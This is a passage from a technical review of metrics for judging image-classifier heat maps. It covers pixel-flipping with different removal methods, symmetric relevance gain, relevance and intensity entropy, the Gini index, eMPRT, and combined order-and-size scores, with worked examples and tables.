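They chose the probability of the original class because, after pixels are flipped, the model can be confident in a class that has nothing to do with the original image. Pieces of another photograph may raise the probability of that photograph's class, and a pattern of blank squares may make the model predict "checkerboard".

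R-OMS scores often differed from what a person would guess. Pieces of real photographs look natural by themselves, but they scored low because they did not match the rest of the image. Flat patches of mean colour look artificial, but one ResNet50 handled them well and another did not. The first was trained with a more elaborate procedure that used heavily altered images. Diffusion scored highest, with scores close to those obtained by leaving the removed patches out of a vision transformer's input.

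Simple replacements such as the mean colour worked better with large pieces of the image, while the two inpainting methods worked better with small ones, which are easier to fill in. Cutting along the outlines of objects raised the scores of the simple replacements, but this isn't necessarily an improvement, because a flat grey patch in the shape of a bird still gives the model information about the bird.

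R-OMS doesn't distinguish a harmless removal from an incomplete one, so a method that left every pixel unchanged would get the best possible score. Diffusion has a milder form of this problem if it repaints part of the evidence from the surroundings. A high R-OMS is a reason to trust the model's response to the altered image, but it doesn't prove that the evidence was removed.

Blücher and colleagues then combined the five removal methods with four piece counts (25, 100, 500 and 5,000) and the two ResNet50 networks, giving 40 set-ups. In each, they ranked five heat-map methods and a random map on 100 ImageNet images. They got 17 different rankings when they removed the most relevant pieces first, and 23 when they removed the least relevant first.

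R-OMS explained much of this disagreement. In set-ups with a low R-OMS, the random map beat established methods in both orders of removal. With the most relevant pieces removed first, the rankings agreed best when R-OMS was high, and R-OMS correlated at 0.79 with how close a ranking was to the most common one. With the least relevant pieces removed first, the correlation was only 0.45 and a medium R-OMS worked best.

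The difference between the two orders comes from how much room each leaves for a good map to stand out. Suppose a random map has an average output of 0.2, on a scale from 0 to 1. A perfect map can lower this by at most 0.2 when the most relevant pieces go first, but it can raise it by up to 0.8 when they go last. If the random map averages 0.8, the limits swap places. Blücher and colleagues combined both gains in the symmetric relevance gain:

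$$\text{SRG} = \text{AUC}_{\text{least relevant first}} - \text{AUC}_{\text{most relevant first}}$$

The random baseline cancels out, so a random map scores 0 on average and the upper limit is always 1. SRG equals the quality gap estimate of Eiras-Franco and colleagues when that estimate is applied to AOPC. It also equals insertion minus deletion if both tests use the same replacement, because restoring the top pixels on a blank canvas produces the same images as removing all the others. In the example with A, B and C, which isn't on a 0-to-1 scale, SRG is 1.5 for the map that splits the credit and 0 for the map that credits A alone.

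SRG reduced the number of different rankings over the 40 set-ups to seven, and the remaining differences were swaps between neighbouring, low-ranked methods. It also reduced the variance of LRP's score over the set-ups to 0.0005, compared with 0.0110 for the gain from removing the most relevant pieces first and 0.0128 for the opposite order.

SRG may also offset some of the advantage of scattered maps. If speckle makes the output fall early in both removal orders, subtracting one area from the other cancels part of the effect. This is a guess, because the study didn't separate the effect of scatter from that of relevance. Even when set-ups agree on a ranking, it could be wrong, since they might all share the same bias.

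For their final comparison, Blücher and colleagues used 25 pieces, cv2 inpainting and the ResNet50 with standard training:

| Method | SRG (higher is better) |
|---|---|
| Shapley values with cv2 inpainting | 0.47 |
| Shapley values with mean colour | 0.40 |
| LRP | 0.35 |
| Saliency, averaged over noisy copies | 0.30 |
| Saliency | 0.25 |
| Integrated Gradients | 0.23 |
| Integrated Gradients, averaged over noisy copies | 0.12 |
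| Gradient × Input | 0.05 |

Shapley values did best when they used the same removal method as the test, but they beat LRP even when the methods differed. Blücher and colleagues take this as reassurance that the removal method doesn't decide the outcome. However, some of the lead may come from the fact that even the mismatched Shapley values were computed by removing the same 25 pieces as the test, whereas LRP produced a relevance for every pixel, which the test then averaged.

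### Removal methods in current studies

Poolpol, Detjen and Petersen (2026), in *Faithful Faithfulness Evaluations*, give a good example of a removal method that makes a test nearly useless. They explained a vision transformer that sorts breast MRI scans into no lesion, benign and malignant. A vision transformer divides an image into patches and uses "attention" to combine information from them, so it can drop a patch by blocking attention to it. Poolpol and colleagues compared this with three fixed replacement values on 116 test scans. These are some of the deletion scores, where lower is better:

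| Ranking | Black | White | Minimum intensity of the scan | Attention blocked |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random | 0.355 | 0.409 | 0.476 | 0.512 |
| Grad-CAM | 0.347 | 0.332 | 0.323 | 0.336 |
| Gradient Attention Rollout | 0.346 | 0.342 | 0.327 | 0.336 |
| HiResCAM | 0.358 | 0.383 | 0.388 | 0.417 |

When removed patches were replaced with black, every method scored within about 0.01 of the random order, and HiResCAM, a variant of Grad-CAM, did slightly worse than random. The scores were not far above the one third expected from guessing among three classes, so the model's confidence probably fell sharply almost regardless of which patches were removed first. The black value was ten standard deviations below the mean, outside the range of the test scans. When patches were removed by blocking attention instead, Grad-CAM's lead over the random order grew from 0.008 to 0.176.

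The four removal methods also fit the pattern that Blücher and colleagues found. The higher the random order scores, the larger Grad-CAM's lead over the random order. Poolpol and colleagues conclude that the removal method strongly affects the ranking, but at the top it mainly swaps Grad-CAM and Gradient Attention Rollout, whose confidence intervals overlap throughout. More seriously, black replacement hides a difference between these two methods and the random order that is obvious under the other three removal methods. The study covers only one model, with an accuracy of 0.57, so these gaps may differ in size for better classifiers.

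SRG still depends somewhat on the removal method. *MambaLIFT* (Kakati and Puhan, 2026), a preprint not yet peer reviewed, uses a score of the same form to compare its new method with MambaLRP, a version of LRP for the same family of networks. Kakati and Puhan tested both methods on two sizes of VMamba, an image classifier that scans the picture in four directions, using 1,000 ImageNet photographs that they hadn't used to choose the settings.

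When Kakati and Puhan replaced pixels with the mean colour, MambaLIFT scored 4.16 against 3.88 on the smaller network and 3.81 against 3.72 on the larger one. These scores are in logits, so they can exceed 1. They then repeated the test with blur on the same heat maps. The 95% confidence interval for MambaLIFT's lead fell from 0.22–0.35 to 0.00–0.12 on the smaller network, and from 0.03–0.16 to an interval that included zero on the larger one. They called MambaLIFT superior under mean colour, but under blur they claim only that it is no worse on the smaller network and equivalent on the larger one.

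They had also used mean-colour replacement to choose the settings of both methods, trying 15 combinations for MambaLIFT and five for MambaLRP, so a smaller lead under a different removal method is not surprising. Only the close comparison between MambaLIFT and MambaLRP depends on the removal method. MambaLIFT's larger lead over Integrated Gradients remained under blur, at about one logit or more on both networks.

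Some researchers now average over several removal methods. *Learn to Rank* (2026) averages over black, mean-colour and blurred replacements and reports the difference between insertion and deletion. Taking the difference is sensible because Blücher and colleagues found that averaging one-sided scores over set-ups can hide the underlying ranking, while averaging SRG preserves it. But an average wouldn't have shown that MambaLIFT's lead shrinks under blur, so the scores for each removal method are worth reporting too.

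## How heat-map entropy is computed and what it rewards

Entropy is computed from only the numbers in the heat map, so it doesn't require running the model, while pixel-flipping runs the model many times for each map. Bhatt, Weller and Moura (2020), in *Evaluating and Aggregating Feature-based Model Explanations*, use entropy to measure how complex an explanation is. They argue that people can't process much information at once, so a good explanation should use few features. Maess and colleagues use the same formula to check for noise.

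### From relevances to effective pixels

Suppose a heat map has $d$ values and $R_i$ is the relevance of pixel $i$. Divide each absolute relevance by the sum of all the absolute relevances:

$$p_i = \frac{|R_i|}{\sum_{j=1}^{d} |R_j|}$$

These shares are never negative and add up to 1, so we can treat them as probabilities and compute their Shannon entropy:

$$H = -\sum_{i=1}^{d} p_i \ln p_i$$

This quantity is the map's relevance entropy. A pixel with zero relevance adds nothing to the sum. The entropy is 0 when a single pixel has all the relevance, and it reaches its maximum, $\ln d$, when all $d$ pixels have the same absolute relevance. For a map of 224 by 224 pixels, the maximum is $\ln 50{,}176 \approx 10.82$.

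Entropy is easier to interpret as $\exp(H)$, the effective number of pixels. If $k$ pixels share the relevance equally and the rest have none, each share is $1/k$, so $H = \ln k$ and $\exp(H) = k$. For an uneven map, $\exp(H)$ is the number of equally relevant pixels that would give the same entropy.

Take a map with relevances 4, 3, 2 and 1. The shares are 0.4, 0.3, 0.2 and 0.1, and the entropy is

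$$H = 0.367 + 0.361 + 0.322 + 0.230 = 1.280$$

The map has $\exp(1.280) \approx 3.6$ effective pixels out of four, so it is only slightly more concentrated than a uniform map.

Because entropy is logarithmic, a small difference in entropy can reflect a much larger difference in the effective number of pixels. Bhatt and colleagues explained a network's output for a handwritten 4 with several methods. The simplest map, from a method called DeepLIFT, had an entropy of 3.688, or about 40 effective pixels out of 784. By combining maps from different methods, they lowered the entropy to 3.208, or about 25 effective pixels. This 13% drop in entropy corresponds to a 38% drop in the effective number of pixels.

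Simply averaging maps can raise the entropy. Bhatt and colleagues give the example of two maps with relevances (−1, 0) and (0, 1). Each has an entropy of 0, but their average, (−0.5, 0.5), has the maximum entropy for two pixels, $\ln 2$.

### What happens to the map before the formula

The formula treats positive and negative relevance alike, so the map 4, −3, 2, −1 also has an entropy of 1.280. But some methods and plotting tools set negative values to zero first. This leaves 4 and 2, which have an entropy of 0.637, or 1.9 effective pixels. The map now looks more concentrated because two of its four values were removed.

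Multiplying every relevance by the same number doesn't change the entropy, but adding a constant does. This matters when software rescales a map so that its lowest value becomes 0 and its highest becomes 1. For example, a 1,000-pixel map with one relevance of +1, one of −1 and 998 of 0 has two effective pixels. After rescaling, the 998 zeros become 0.5, and the map has about 999 effective pixels.

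Colour images raise another question, because many methods give each pixel three relevances, one each for red, green and blue. Suppose pixel A has the relevances +5, −4 and 0, and pixel B has +1, 0 and 0. The result depends on how we combine them:

| Treatment of the colour channels | Values | Entropy | Effective number |
|---|---|---|---|
| Add them | 1, 1 | 0.693 | 2.0 pixels |
| Take the Euclidean norm | 6.4, 1 | 0.396 | 1.5 pixels |
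| Keep them apart | 5, −4, 0, 1, 0, 0 | 0.943 | 2.6 values |

Samek and colleagues summed the channels for LRP but took their norm for the gradient and deconvolution. Values of opposite sign within a pixel can cancel in a sum but not in a norm, so some of the differences in complexity they found between these methods could come from this choice.

Enlarging a coarse map also raises its entropy. Suppose a Grad-CAM map has 7 by 7 cells and we copy each cell into a block of 32 by 32 pixels. The entropy rises by $\ln 1{,}024 \approx 6.93$. A map with one active cell therefore goes from 0, the best possible score, to 6.93, which is the lowest entropy any 7 by 7 map can have after this enlargement. A speckled gradient map with 500 effective pixels scores better, with an entropy of about 6.21. Software usually blends neighbouring cells instead of copying them, which spreads the relevance further.

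Dividing the entropy by its maximum doesn't solve this problem, because the score of the one-cell map still rises from 0 to 0.64. If the software copies cells, dividing the effective number of pixels by the total number solves it, giving 1/49, or about 2% of the image, at both sizes.

Cell size can also change how two maps compare. For example, one map might highlight a solid block of 32 by 32 pixels and another 1,024 pixels scattered evenly over the image, all with the same relevance. Both have an entropy of 6.93, because the formula doesn't depend on where the pixels are. If we average each map over a 7 by 7 grid and the block fills one cell, its entropy drops to 0, while the scattered map's drops to about 3.89, the maximum for 49 cells.

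*Rethinking Brain Decoding with CLIP* (2026) compares CLIP, a model that links images with text, to versions trained to resist small adversarial changes to their input. Averaging the heat maps over larger areas changed the distribution of relevance more for the robust versions than for the original CLIP. Comparing the maps at only one scale would therefore give an incomplete picture of how concentrated they are.

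The base of the logarithm changes the entropy values but not the ranking of the maps. In base 2, the map 4, 3, 2, 1 has an entropy of 1.846 bits instead of 1.280 nats. The effective number is still 3.6 if we compute it as $2^{1.846}$.

A published entropy score can be hard to interpret without knowing the logarithm base and how the colour channels were handled. For ImageNet, Maess and colleagues report a median entropy of 10.99 for LRP at its best setting. The maximum for one value per pixel with natural logarithms is 10.82, so they must have kept the colour channels separate, used a different base, or both. With natural logarithms and separate channels, 10.99 means about 59,000 effective values out of 150,528, or 39%. With base 2 and one value per pixel, it means about 2,000 effective pixels out of 50,176, or 4%. This uncertainty doesn't affect the ranking of methods within their study if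 they treated all the maps alike, but it prevents comparison with scores from other studies.

### Intensity entropy and file size

Samek and colleagues also reported the "image entropy" of their heat maps, but they computed it with MATLAB's entropy function, which measures something else. It sorts the pixels into a histogram by brightness, usually with 256 bins, and calculates the entropy of the histogram. If a fraction $q_b$ of the pixels falls into bin $b$, the intensity entropy is

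$$H_{\text{int}} = -\sum_{b=1}^{B} q_b \ln q_b$$

MATLAB uses base 2 instead of the natural logarithm. Relevance entropy measures how evenly the pixels share the relevance, while intensity entropy measures how varied their values are. The two can rank maps in opposite orders:

| Map | Relevance entropy | Intensity entropy |
|---|---|---|
| 1, 1, 1, 1 | 1.386 (highest possible) | 0 (lowest possible) |
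| 4, 3, 2, 1 | 1.280 | 1.386 |

The uniform map has the worst relevance entropy because every pixel has an equal share of the relevance, but the best intensity entropy because all its values fall into the same bin. In the second map, each value falls into its own bin if the bins are narrow enough.

The two scores tend to agree on maps where a few pixels stand out against an empty background. Most values then fall into the bin around zero, which lowers the intensity entropy, and the few bright pixels hold most of the relevance, which lowers the relevance entropy. But a low score on one does not guarantee a low score on the other.

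The size of a compressed image file is a third measure of complexity. Samek and colleagues saved their heat maps as PNG and JPEG files, expecting good maps to compress better than noisy ones. For ILSVRC2012, the PNG files averaged 177 KB for the gradient, 164 KB for deconvolution and 154 KB for LRP. The JPEG files averaged 22, 18 and 13 KB. LRP also had the lowest intensity entropy, and its PNG file was the smallest for almost every image.

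Unlike either entropy, file size depends on how the pixels are arranged. If we shuffle the pixels of a smooth heat map, both entropies stay the same, but the file grows because neighbouring pixels no longer resemble each other. File size is therefore better at detecting grain, but it also depends on resolution, colour scheme and file format. LRP's files were 13% smaller than the gradient's in PNG but 41% smaller in JPEG, so the percentage is a poor measure of how much simpler the maps were.

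The file sizes may also reflect the explanation method more than the image. LRP's maps averaged 154 or 155 KB as PNG files on SUN397, MIT Places and ILSVRC2012, although we might expect more complex maps for the first two, since evidence can be almost everywhere in cluttered scenes. The fine texture of the maps may take up most of the file and hide differences in how widely the evidence is spread.

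### The Gini index and Sparsity

Economists use the Gini index to measure inequality of income or wealth. Applied to a heat map, it measures how unequally the pixels share the relevance. If $r_{(k)}$ is the $k$-th smallest absolute relevance, the index is

$$G = 1 - 2\sum_{k=1}^{d} \frac{r_{(k)}}{\sum_j r_{(j)}} \cdot \frac{d - k + \frac{1}{2}}{d}$$

The Gini index is 0 for a uniform map and close to 1 when one pixel out of many has all the relevance. A high Gini index therefore corresponds to low relevance entropy. *Do Sparse Subnetworks Exhibit Cognitively Aligned Attention* (2025) applies the index to heat maps of pruned networks, which have had some of their weights removed, and treats sparser maps as easier for people to understand.

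Hurley and Rickard (2008), in *Comparing Measures of Sparsity*, checked fifteen measures against six criteria, and only the Gini index met them all. The entropies they checked use different formulas from relevance entropy, but we can apply the same criteria to it. It fails two of them:

- Duplicating every value should leave the score unchanged, but it raises relevance entropy by $\ln 2$.
- Adding zeros should make a map count as sparser, but relevance entropy stays the same.

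Neither failure matters when all the maps have the same size. The effective number of pixels divided by the total number meets both criteria.

Gomez and colleagues use a simpler measure, which they call Sparsity. They rescale the map so that its values run from 0 to 1 and then divide the maximum by the mean:

$$\text{Sparsity} = \frac{S_{\max}}{S_{\text{mean}}} = \frac{1}{S_{\text{mean}}}$$

In their test on bird photographs, Grad-CAM had a Sparsity of 5.28, meaning the average pixel was 19% as bright as the brightest one. RISE scored 6.63, and Ablation-CAM, a relative of Grad-CAM, scored 8.54. Sparsity suits maps like these, where zero means "not relevant", but it can fail on maps with negative values. In the earlier map of 1,000 pixels with one +1 and one −1, rescaling turns the zeros into 0.5 and gives a Sparsity of 2. If both relevant pixels were +1, the Sparsity would be 500.

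The three measures often agree, but not always:

| Map | Relevance entropy (lower is sparser) | Gini index (higher is sparser) | Sparsity (higher is sparser) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1, 1, 1, 1 | 1.386 | 0 | Undefined |
| 4, 3, 2, 1 | 1.280 | 0.25 | 2 |
| 1, 1, 0, 0 | 0.693 | 0.50 | 2 |
| 10, 1, 1, 1 | 0.794 | 0.52 | 4 |
| 1, 0, 0, 0 | 0 | 0.75 | 4 |

A map with pixel relevances 1, 1, 0, 0 is more concentrated by relevance entropy than one with 10, 1, 1, 1, because the three weak pixels in the second map still share 23% of the relevance. The second map is more concentrated by the Gini index and Sparsity, because one pixel dominates it. Sparsity depends only on the minimum, maximum and mean, so 4, 3, 2, 1 gets the same score as 1, 1, 0, 0.

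### What a low relevance entropy rewards

A low relevance entropy means that a few pixels hold most of the relevance, whether or not the model used those pixels. If we put all the relevance on one pixel in the corner of the cockatoo photograph, the map gets a perfect score of 0 for any model and any target class. Shuffling the pixels of a good map doesn't change its score. Sparsity doesn't use the model's output either. Gomez and colleagues acknowledge that it has the same limitation and intend it to complement tests that do use the output.

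A correct map can get the worst possible score. If a model adds up all the pixels of an image and each contributes equally, the correct map is uniform and has the maximum entropy. Bhatt and colleagues call such an explanation complex "even if it is faithful", because they want to measure how hard an explanation is to understand.

The score can also change when the same explanation method is applied to a different model. Chalasani, Chen and colleagues (2018), in *Concise Explanations of Neural Networks using Adversarial Training*, compared ordinary networks with networks trained on adversarial images. To make these images, an adversary changes each pixel by up to a small amount $\varepsilon$, in whatever way increases the network's error most.

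Chalasani and colleagues prove that, under certain assumptions, this training shrinks the weights of weakly predictive features towards zero in one-layer networks. The further $\varepsilon$ exceeds a feature's average association with the correct label, the faster its weight shrinks. With most of these weights near zero, Integrated Gradients produces sparser maps. The maps also became sparser in experiments with deeper networks on MNIST and Fashion-MNIST, a dataset of clothing images, with little or no loss of accuracy on ordinary images.

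A spread-out map of an ordinary network may be faithful, because the network may use many weak features. Entropy can help compare explanation methods only if they explain the same model, and even then the more concentrated map may leave out evidence the model uses.

Relevance entropy penalises two common faults, noise over the whole image and excessive blur. A uniform blur gives each of the 50,176 pixels the same share of the relevance and has the maximum entropy of 10.82. Drawing every relevance at random from a normal distribution centred on zero gives an entropy of about 10.54, or roughly 37,800 effective pixels, because no small group of pixels holds much of the total. A map that evenly highlights a quarter of the image scores 9.44, which is clearly better than either.

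The scores for noise and blur are so close that entropy alone can't show which fault a map has. Someone who sees a high entropy needs to look at the map, or measure how grainy it is another way, before deciding whether to smooth it more or less.

Noise can also get a good score if a few of its values are extreme. Suppose 100 pixels of the random map are replaced with spikes 1,000 times as large as the average absolute relevance. The spikes then hold two thirds of the relevance, and the effective number of pixels falls from about 37,800 to 1,370, the same as for an evenly highlighted patch of 37 by 37 pixels. The rest of the noise remains, but dividing by the total shrinks its share. Maess and colleagues found this problem in SmoothGrad maps with little smoothing.

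Intensity entropy has the same weakness if its bins cover the map's whole range. With 100 bins, the spikes stretch the range so far that nearly all the other pixels fall into one bin, and the entropy drops almost to zero. Clipping extreme values before calculating either entropy would reduce the effect, but the result would depend on the clipping threshold.

### Comparing entropy before and after randomising the model

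Entropy can still be used in a test that involves the model. In 2018, Adebayo and colleagues proposed the Model Parameter Randomisation Test (MPRT), which replaces a network's learned weights with random ones, layer by layer, and checks how much the heat map changes. If the map stays the same, it can't depend on what the network learned.

The original test measures the similarity between the two maps, which can favour noisy methods. Two maps full of unrelated noise have a low similarity, so a noisy method can seem very responsive to the model's weights. Hedström, Weber and colleagues (2024), in *A Fresh Look at Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps*, propose Efficient MPRT (eMPRT), which compares the entropies of the maps instead. If $e$ is the original map and $\hat{e}$ is the map after all the weights have become random, the score is

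$$\text{eMPRT} = \frac{H_{\text{int}}(\hat{e}) - H_{\text{int}}(e)}{H_{\text{int}}(e)}$$

A higher score is better. Hedström and colleagues reason that randomising a network makes its outputs less certain, so a faithful heat map of the randomised network should contain less information and have higher entropy. The test needs only two heat maps per image, one before randomisation and one after.

eMPRT uses intensity entropy, with 100 bins. Hedström and colleagues chose it because it keeps the signs of the relevances and doesn't require a separate normalisation step. They set the number of bins by experiment, after standard statistical rules for choosing it gave inconsistent results.

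The choice of entropy can reverse the result. Suppose randomisation turns the map 4, 3, 2, 1 into 1, 1, 1, 1. The relevance entropy rises by 8%, which would count in the method's favour. The intensity entropy falls from 1.386 to 0, so eMPRT is −1, the worst possible score, even though the map has lost all information about which pixels matter.

Comparing entropies also misses some changes that a similarity measure would detect. If the map changes from 4, 3, 2, 1 to 1, 2, 3, 4, the ranking of the pixels reverses, but eMPRT is 0. If a map's entropy is high to begin with, it can't rise much further. With 100 bins, the maximum is 4.61, so a map that starts at 4.0 can gain at most 15%, while one that starts at 2.0 can gain up to 130%. This limit removes the advantage of noisy methods, but it also makes the score depend on how varied the original map was.

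Hedström and colleagues tested ten explanation methods on ImageNet, MNIST and Fashion-MNIST. Even with fully random weights, no method's maps reached the entropy of a completely random map. No method was best on every task. Guided backpropagation ranked above the gradient and SmoothGrad, which contradicts what Adebayo and colleagues concluded.

Random heat maps served as a control. They should rank last, since they don't depend on the model and their entropy should stay about the same. They ranked lower under eMPRT than under the original test, which supports eMPRT. But in some settings LRP, Grad-CAM or SmoothGrad ranked slightly lower than the random maps. This could mean that those methods' maps hardly depend on the model, or that they changed in ways that don't raise intensity entropy.

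Hedström and colleagues compared the tests by checking whether small disturbances to the image or model left each test's results unchanged and large ones changed them. They summarised this as a reliability score from 0 to 1. eMPRT scored between 0.55 and 0.74, higher than the original test in 12 of 16 combinations of dataset, network and explanation methods. Its advantage was clearest on MNIST, where it scored higher in all four comparisons by more than one standard deviation. On ImageNet it scored higher in five of eight comparisons, and the gaps in either direction were at most 0.03.

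## One score reads the order of pixels, the other the sizes of relevances

Pixel-flipping uses a heat map only to order the pixels, while relevance entropy depends only on the sizes of the relevances. The formulas alone therefore don't let us infer anything about a map's result on one score from its result on the other. Two short arguments show this, and they are simplest for maps without negative values.

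### Two invariances

Suppose we replace every relevance $R_i$ with $g(R_i)$, where $g$ is a strictly increasing function, such as squaring. PF-AUC stays the same:

1. If $R_i > R_j$, then $g(R_i) > g(R_j)$, and tied pixels stay tied, so the removal order doesn't change.
2. The same removal order produces the same damaged images.
3. The model gives the same outputs for the same images, so the area under the curve is the same.

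The argument also covers AOPC, insertion and SRG. *A Dual-Perspective Approach to Evaluating* (2023) points out that ROAR and ROAD also use only the ranking. But the argument fails when a test ranks square patches by their average relevance. A patch with relevances 5 and 0 ranks below one with 3 and 3, because their averages are 2.5 and 3. Squaring each relevance changes the averages to 12.5 and 9, which reverses the order.

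Entropy, by contrast, can change greatly while the order of pixels stays the same. If a map's relevances are all positive, with one pixel above the rest, raising every relevance to a power $p > 0$ preserves their order and therefore the PF-AUC. A large $p$ brings the top pixel's share close to 1 and the entropy close to 0. A $p$ close to zero makes the shares nearly equal and brings the entropy close to $\ln d$. For a map of 224 by 224 pixels, the same PF-AUC can therefore occur with any entropy between 0 and 10.82.

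Now suppose we keep the relevances but shuffle them among the pixels. Entropy stays the same:

1. The total doesn't change, so the shares are the same numbers in different places.
2. Entropy adds up one term, $-p_i \ln p_i$, for each share, and the order of the terms doesn't affect the sum.

If all the relevances differ, shuffling can produce any removal order, so it can take PF-AUC from the best possible value to the worst.

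The four-pixel model, whose pixels contribute 4, 3, 2 and 1 to the output, shows both effects. The second map below is the first with each relevance raised to the fourth power, and the fourth map is the third with the same change.

| Heat map | PF-AUC (lower is better) | Relevance entropy (lower is more concentrated) |
|---|---|---|
| 4, 3, 2, 1 | 4.0 | 1.28 |
| 256, 81, 16, 1 | 4.0 | 0.73 |
| 1, 2, 3, 4 | 6.0 | 1.28 |
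| 1, 16, 81, 256 | 6.0 | 0.73 |

The last map scores better than the first on entropy, although the first gives every pixel's exact contribution and the last ranks the pixels backwards. Using both scores rules out the last map but still doesn't put the first on top, because the second map ties with the first on PF-AUC and scores better on entropy. Yet the second map assigns 72% of the relevance to the top pixel, which contributes 40% of the output.

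Whether the second map is wrong depends on how people read it. Shanklin, Němeček and Biega (2026), in *Navigating Disagreement Among Criteria for Evaluating Explanation Faithfulness*, argue that relevances alone don't determine how to read them. A reader can take them as a prediction of how the output would change, as a ranking, or as a way to select the top few features. If the maps are only rankings, the first two are equally good and PF-AUC correctly gives them the same score. If they are predictions, the second map is wrong and neither score reflects the error.

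### What changes with negative relevances

Both invariances still hold for signed maps, provided the test sorts pixels by signed relevance. Entropy ignores signs, so changing the sign of every relevance in the map 4, 3, 2, 1 leaves the entropy at 1.28. But the change reverses the pixel order, which raises PF-AUC from 4.0 to 6.0.

Adding a constant to every relevance leaves the removal order unchanged but can change the entropy. In a map without negative values, adding a positive constant never lowers the entropy, because it makes the shares more equal. In a map with negative values, it can lower the entropy. For example, the map 2, 1, −1, −2 has an entropy of 1.33, and adding 2 turns it into 4, 3, 1, 0, with an entropy of 0.97.

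Some researchers sort by absolute relevance instead. Sarpong and Commey describe deletion as following "decreasing order of attribution" in one place and "decreasing order of attribution magnitude" in another, which are the same only if no relevance is negative. Suppose four pixels contribute 4, 3, 2 and −5, and the heat map assigns them exactly these relevances. Sorting by signed relevance gives outputs of 4, 0, −3, −5 and 0, and a PF-AUC of −0.8, the best possible. Sorting by absolute relevance removes the −5 first, which gives outputs of 4, 9, 5, 2 and 0, and a PF-AUC of 4.0. Random orders average 2.0, so sorting by absolute relevance makes a perfectly correct map score worse than the random average.

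### The same order with different sizes

Gomez and colleagues demonstrated the first invariance on a photograph of a bird. They took a heat map from Score-CAM, a relative of Grad-CAM, multiplied its values by a coefficient and applied the softmax function. A larger coefficient concentrates more of the total in the strongest cells. The resulting maps range from diffuse to tightly focused, but they all have the same deletion and insertion areas. Applied to the map 4, 3, 2, 1, this procedure lowers the entropy from 1.28 to 0.95 with a coefficient of 1 and to 0.21 with a coefficient of 3, while the PF-AUC stays at 4.0.

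The two scores can also rank real methods differently. Gomez and colleagues compared six methods on one ResNet50, using the bird dataset CUB-200-2011. The table leaves out the method that came last on both scores.

| Method | Deletion area (lower is better) | Sparsity (higher is more concentrated) |
|---|---|---|
| Grad-CAM++ | 0.0161 | 6.73 |
| Score-CAM | 0.0207 | 5.96 |
| Ablation-CAM | 0.0215 | 8.54 |
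| RISE | 0.0279 | 6.63 |
| Grad-CAM | 0.0286 | 5.28 |

Grad-CAM++ has the best deletion area, but Ablation-CAM is clearly the most concentrated. Score-CAM also does better than RISE on deletion but worse on Sparsity. Still, the two scores agree on seven of the ten pairs of methods, far more than we would expect from the invariances alone. Relevance entropy is a different measure from Sparsity, so it might rank the methods somewhat differently.

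An example with tabular data separates order from size more clearly. In *Stability Bands for Feature Attribution*, Delbianco and Tohmé (2026) modelled the prices of 807 mobile phones from seven characteristics. They compared three ways of dividing credit among the characteristics for the model as a whole: LIME; SHAP, which approximates Shapley values; and the nucleolus, a solution from game theory that minimises the complaint of the worst-treated group of players.

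The nucleolus, SHAP and LIME ranked the characteristics identically, so all three had an AOPC of 0.980, compared with 0.666 for random orders. Their Gini indices were 0.616, 0.556 and 0.531, respectively, and their relevance entropies, calculated from the published shares, were about 1.22, 1.35 and 1.38. The nucleolus assigns 6.7% of the relevance to the phone's main camera, while LIME assigns 14.8%. That difference would matter to anyone studying how much the camera affects the price, but a deletion test can't show which figure is more accurate.

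In Delbianco and Tohmé's second model, which forecasts retail orders, the ranking did differ between methods. A version of SHAP for decision trees had a slightly higher AOPC than the Shapley value of their own game (0.390 against 0.380), but less than half the Gini index (0.257 against 0.581).

### Why the scores often agree

In heat maps from real methods, the order of the pixels and the sizes of their relevances are related. Noise, one of the most common faults in these maps, usually damages both. Suppose ten pixels of a 1,000-pixel image contribute 1 each to the output and the rest contribute nothing. The correct map has ten effective pixels and a PF-AUC of 0.05. Now suppose we add normally distributed noise with a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 1 to every relevance.

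The background pixels now hold nearly all of the absolute relevance, so the effective number of pixels rises from 10 to about 750. The noise also moves a real pixel whose relevance stays at 1 behind about 157 background pixels in the ranking, and PF-AUC rises to about 2.4, roughly halfway to the 5.0 of a random order. Both scores therefore rank the clean and noisy maps the same way.

This probably explains much of the agreement that Maess and colleagues found between the two scores for LRP. Both scores were better at intermediate values of gamma than at the very small values that produce noisy maps. Entropy does not penalise noise with a few extreme values, though, as in lightly smoothed SmoothGrad maps.

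### Scores that use order and size together

Gomez and colleagues proposed two scores that use the sizes as well as the order. Deletion correlation masks the cells of the map in the usual order, but instead of an area, it measures the linear correlation between each cell's relevance and the drop in output when that cell disappears. If $s_k$ is the relevance of the cell masked at step $k$ and $c_k$ is the output after that step, then

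$$\text{DC} = \text{corr}_k\left(s_k,\; c_{k-1} - c_k\right)$$

Insertion correlation does the same, but it restores cells to a blurred image and uses the rise in output instead of the drop. Gomez and colleagues call a map calibrated if the ratio between any two relevances equals the ratio between their effects on the output. They intend the correlations to measure calibration.

*On the Faithfulness of Vision Transformer Explanations* (Wu, Kang and colleagues, 2024) introduces the Salience-guided Faithfulness Coefficient (SaCo). SaCo sorts the pixels into groups by relevance, usually ten, and replaces each group separately with the image's mean value, rather than removing pixels cumulatively. For every pair of groups, it adds the difference in relevance to a total if the group with more relevance also causes the larger drop, and subtracts it otherwise. Dividing this total by the sum of all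 the differences, ignoring sign, gives a score from −1 to 1.

*Attribution Quality Metrics with Magnitude Alignment* (Walker, Simon and colleagues, 2024) introduces Magnitude Aligned Scoring (MAS), which starts from the ordinary deletion or insertion curve. At each step, MAS compares the model's output, rescaled to run from 0 to 1, with the share of the map's relevance still in the image. It then adds the average gap between the two to the deletion area, or subtracts it from the insertion area, as a penalty.

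These are the results for the four maps above, treating each pixel as its own group, and for a fifth map that adds 100 to every relevance of the correct one:

| Heat map | Deletion correlation (best: 1) | SaCo (best: 1) | MAS gap for deletion (best: 0) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4, 3, 2, 1 | 1.00 | 1 | 0 |
| 256, 81, 16, 1 | 0.92 | 1 | 0.13 |
| 1, 2, 3, 4 | −1.00 | −1 | 0.20 |
| 1, 16, 81, 256 | −0.92 | −1 | 0.33 |
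| 104, 103, 102, 101 | 1.00 | 1 | 0.10 |

SaCo can't separate the first two maps, because it uses the sizes only to weight mistakes in the order, and neither map makes any. Deletion correlation separates them, but it gives the fifth map a perfect score, because adding a constant to every relevance doesn't change a linear correlation. The fifth map makes the four pixels look almost equally relevant, so it is badly calibrated by Gomez and colleagues' own definition.

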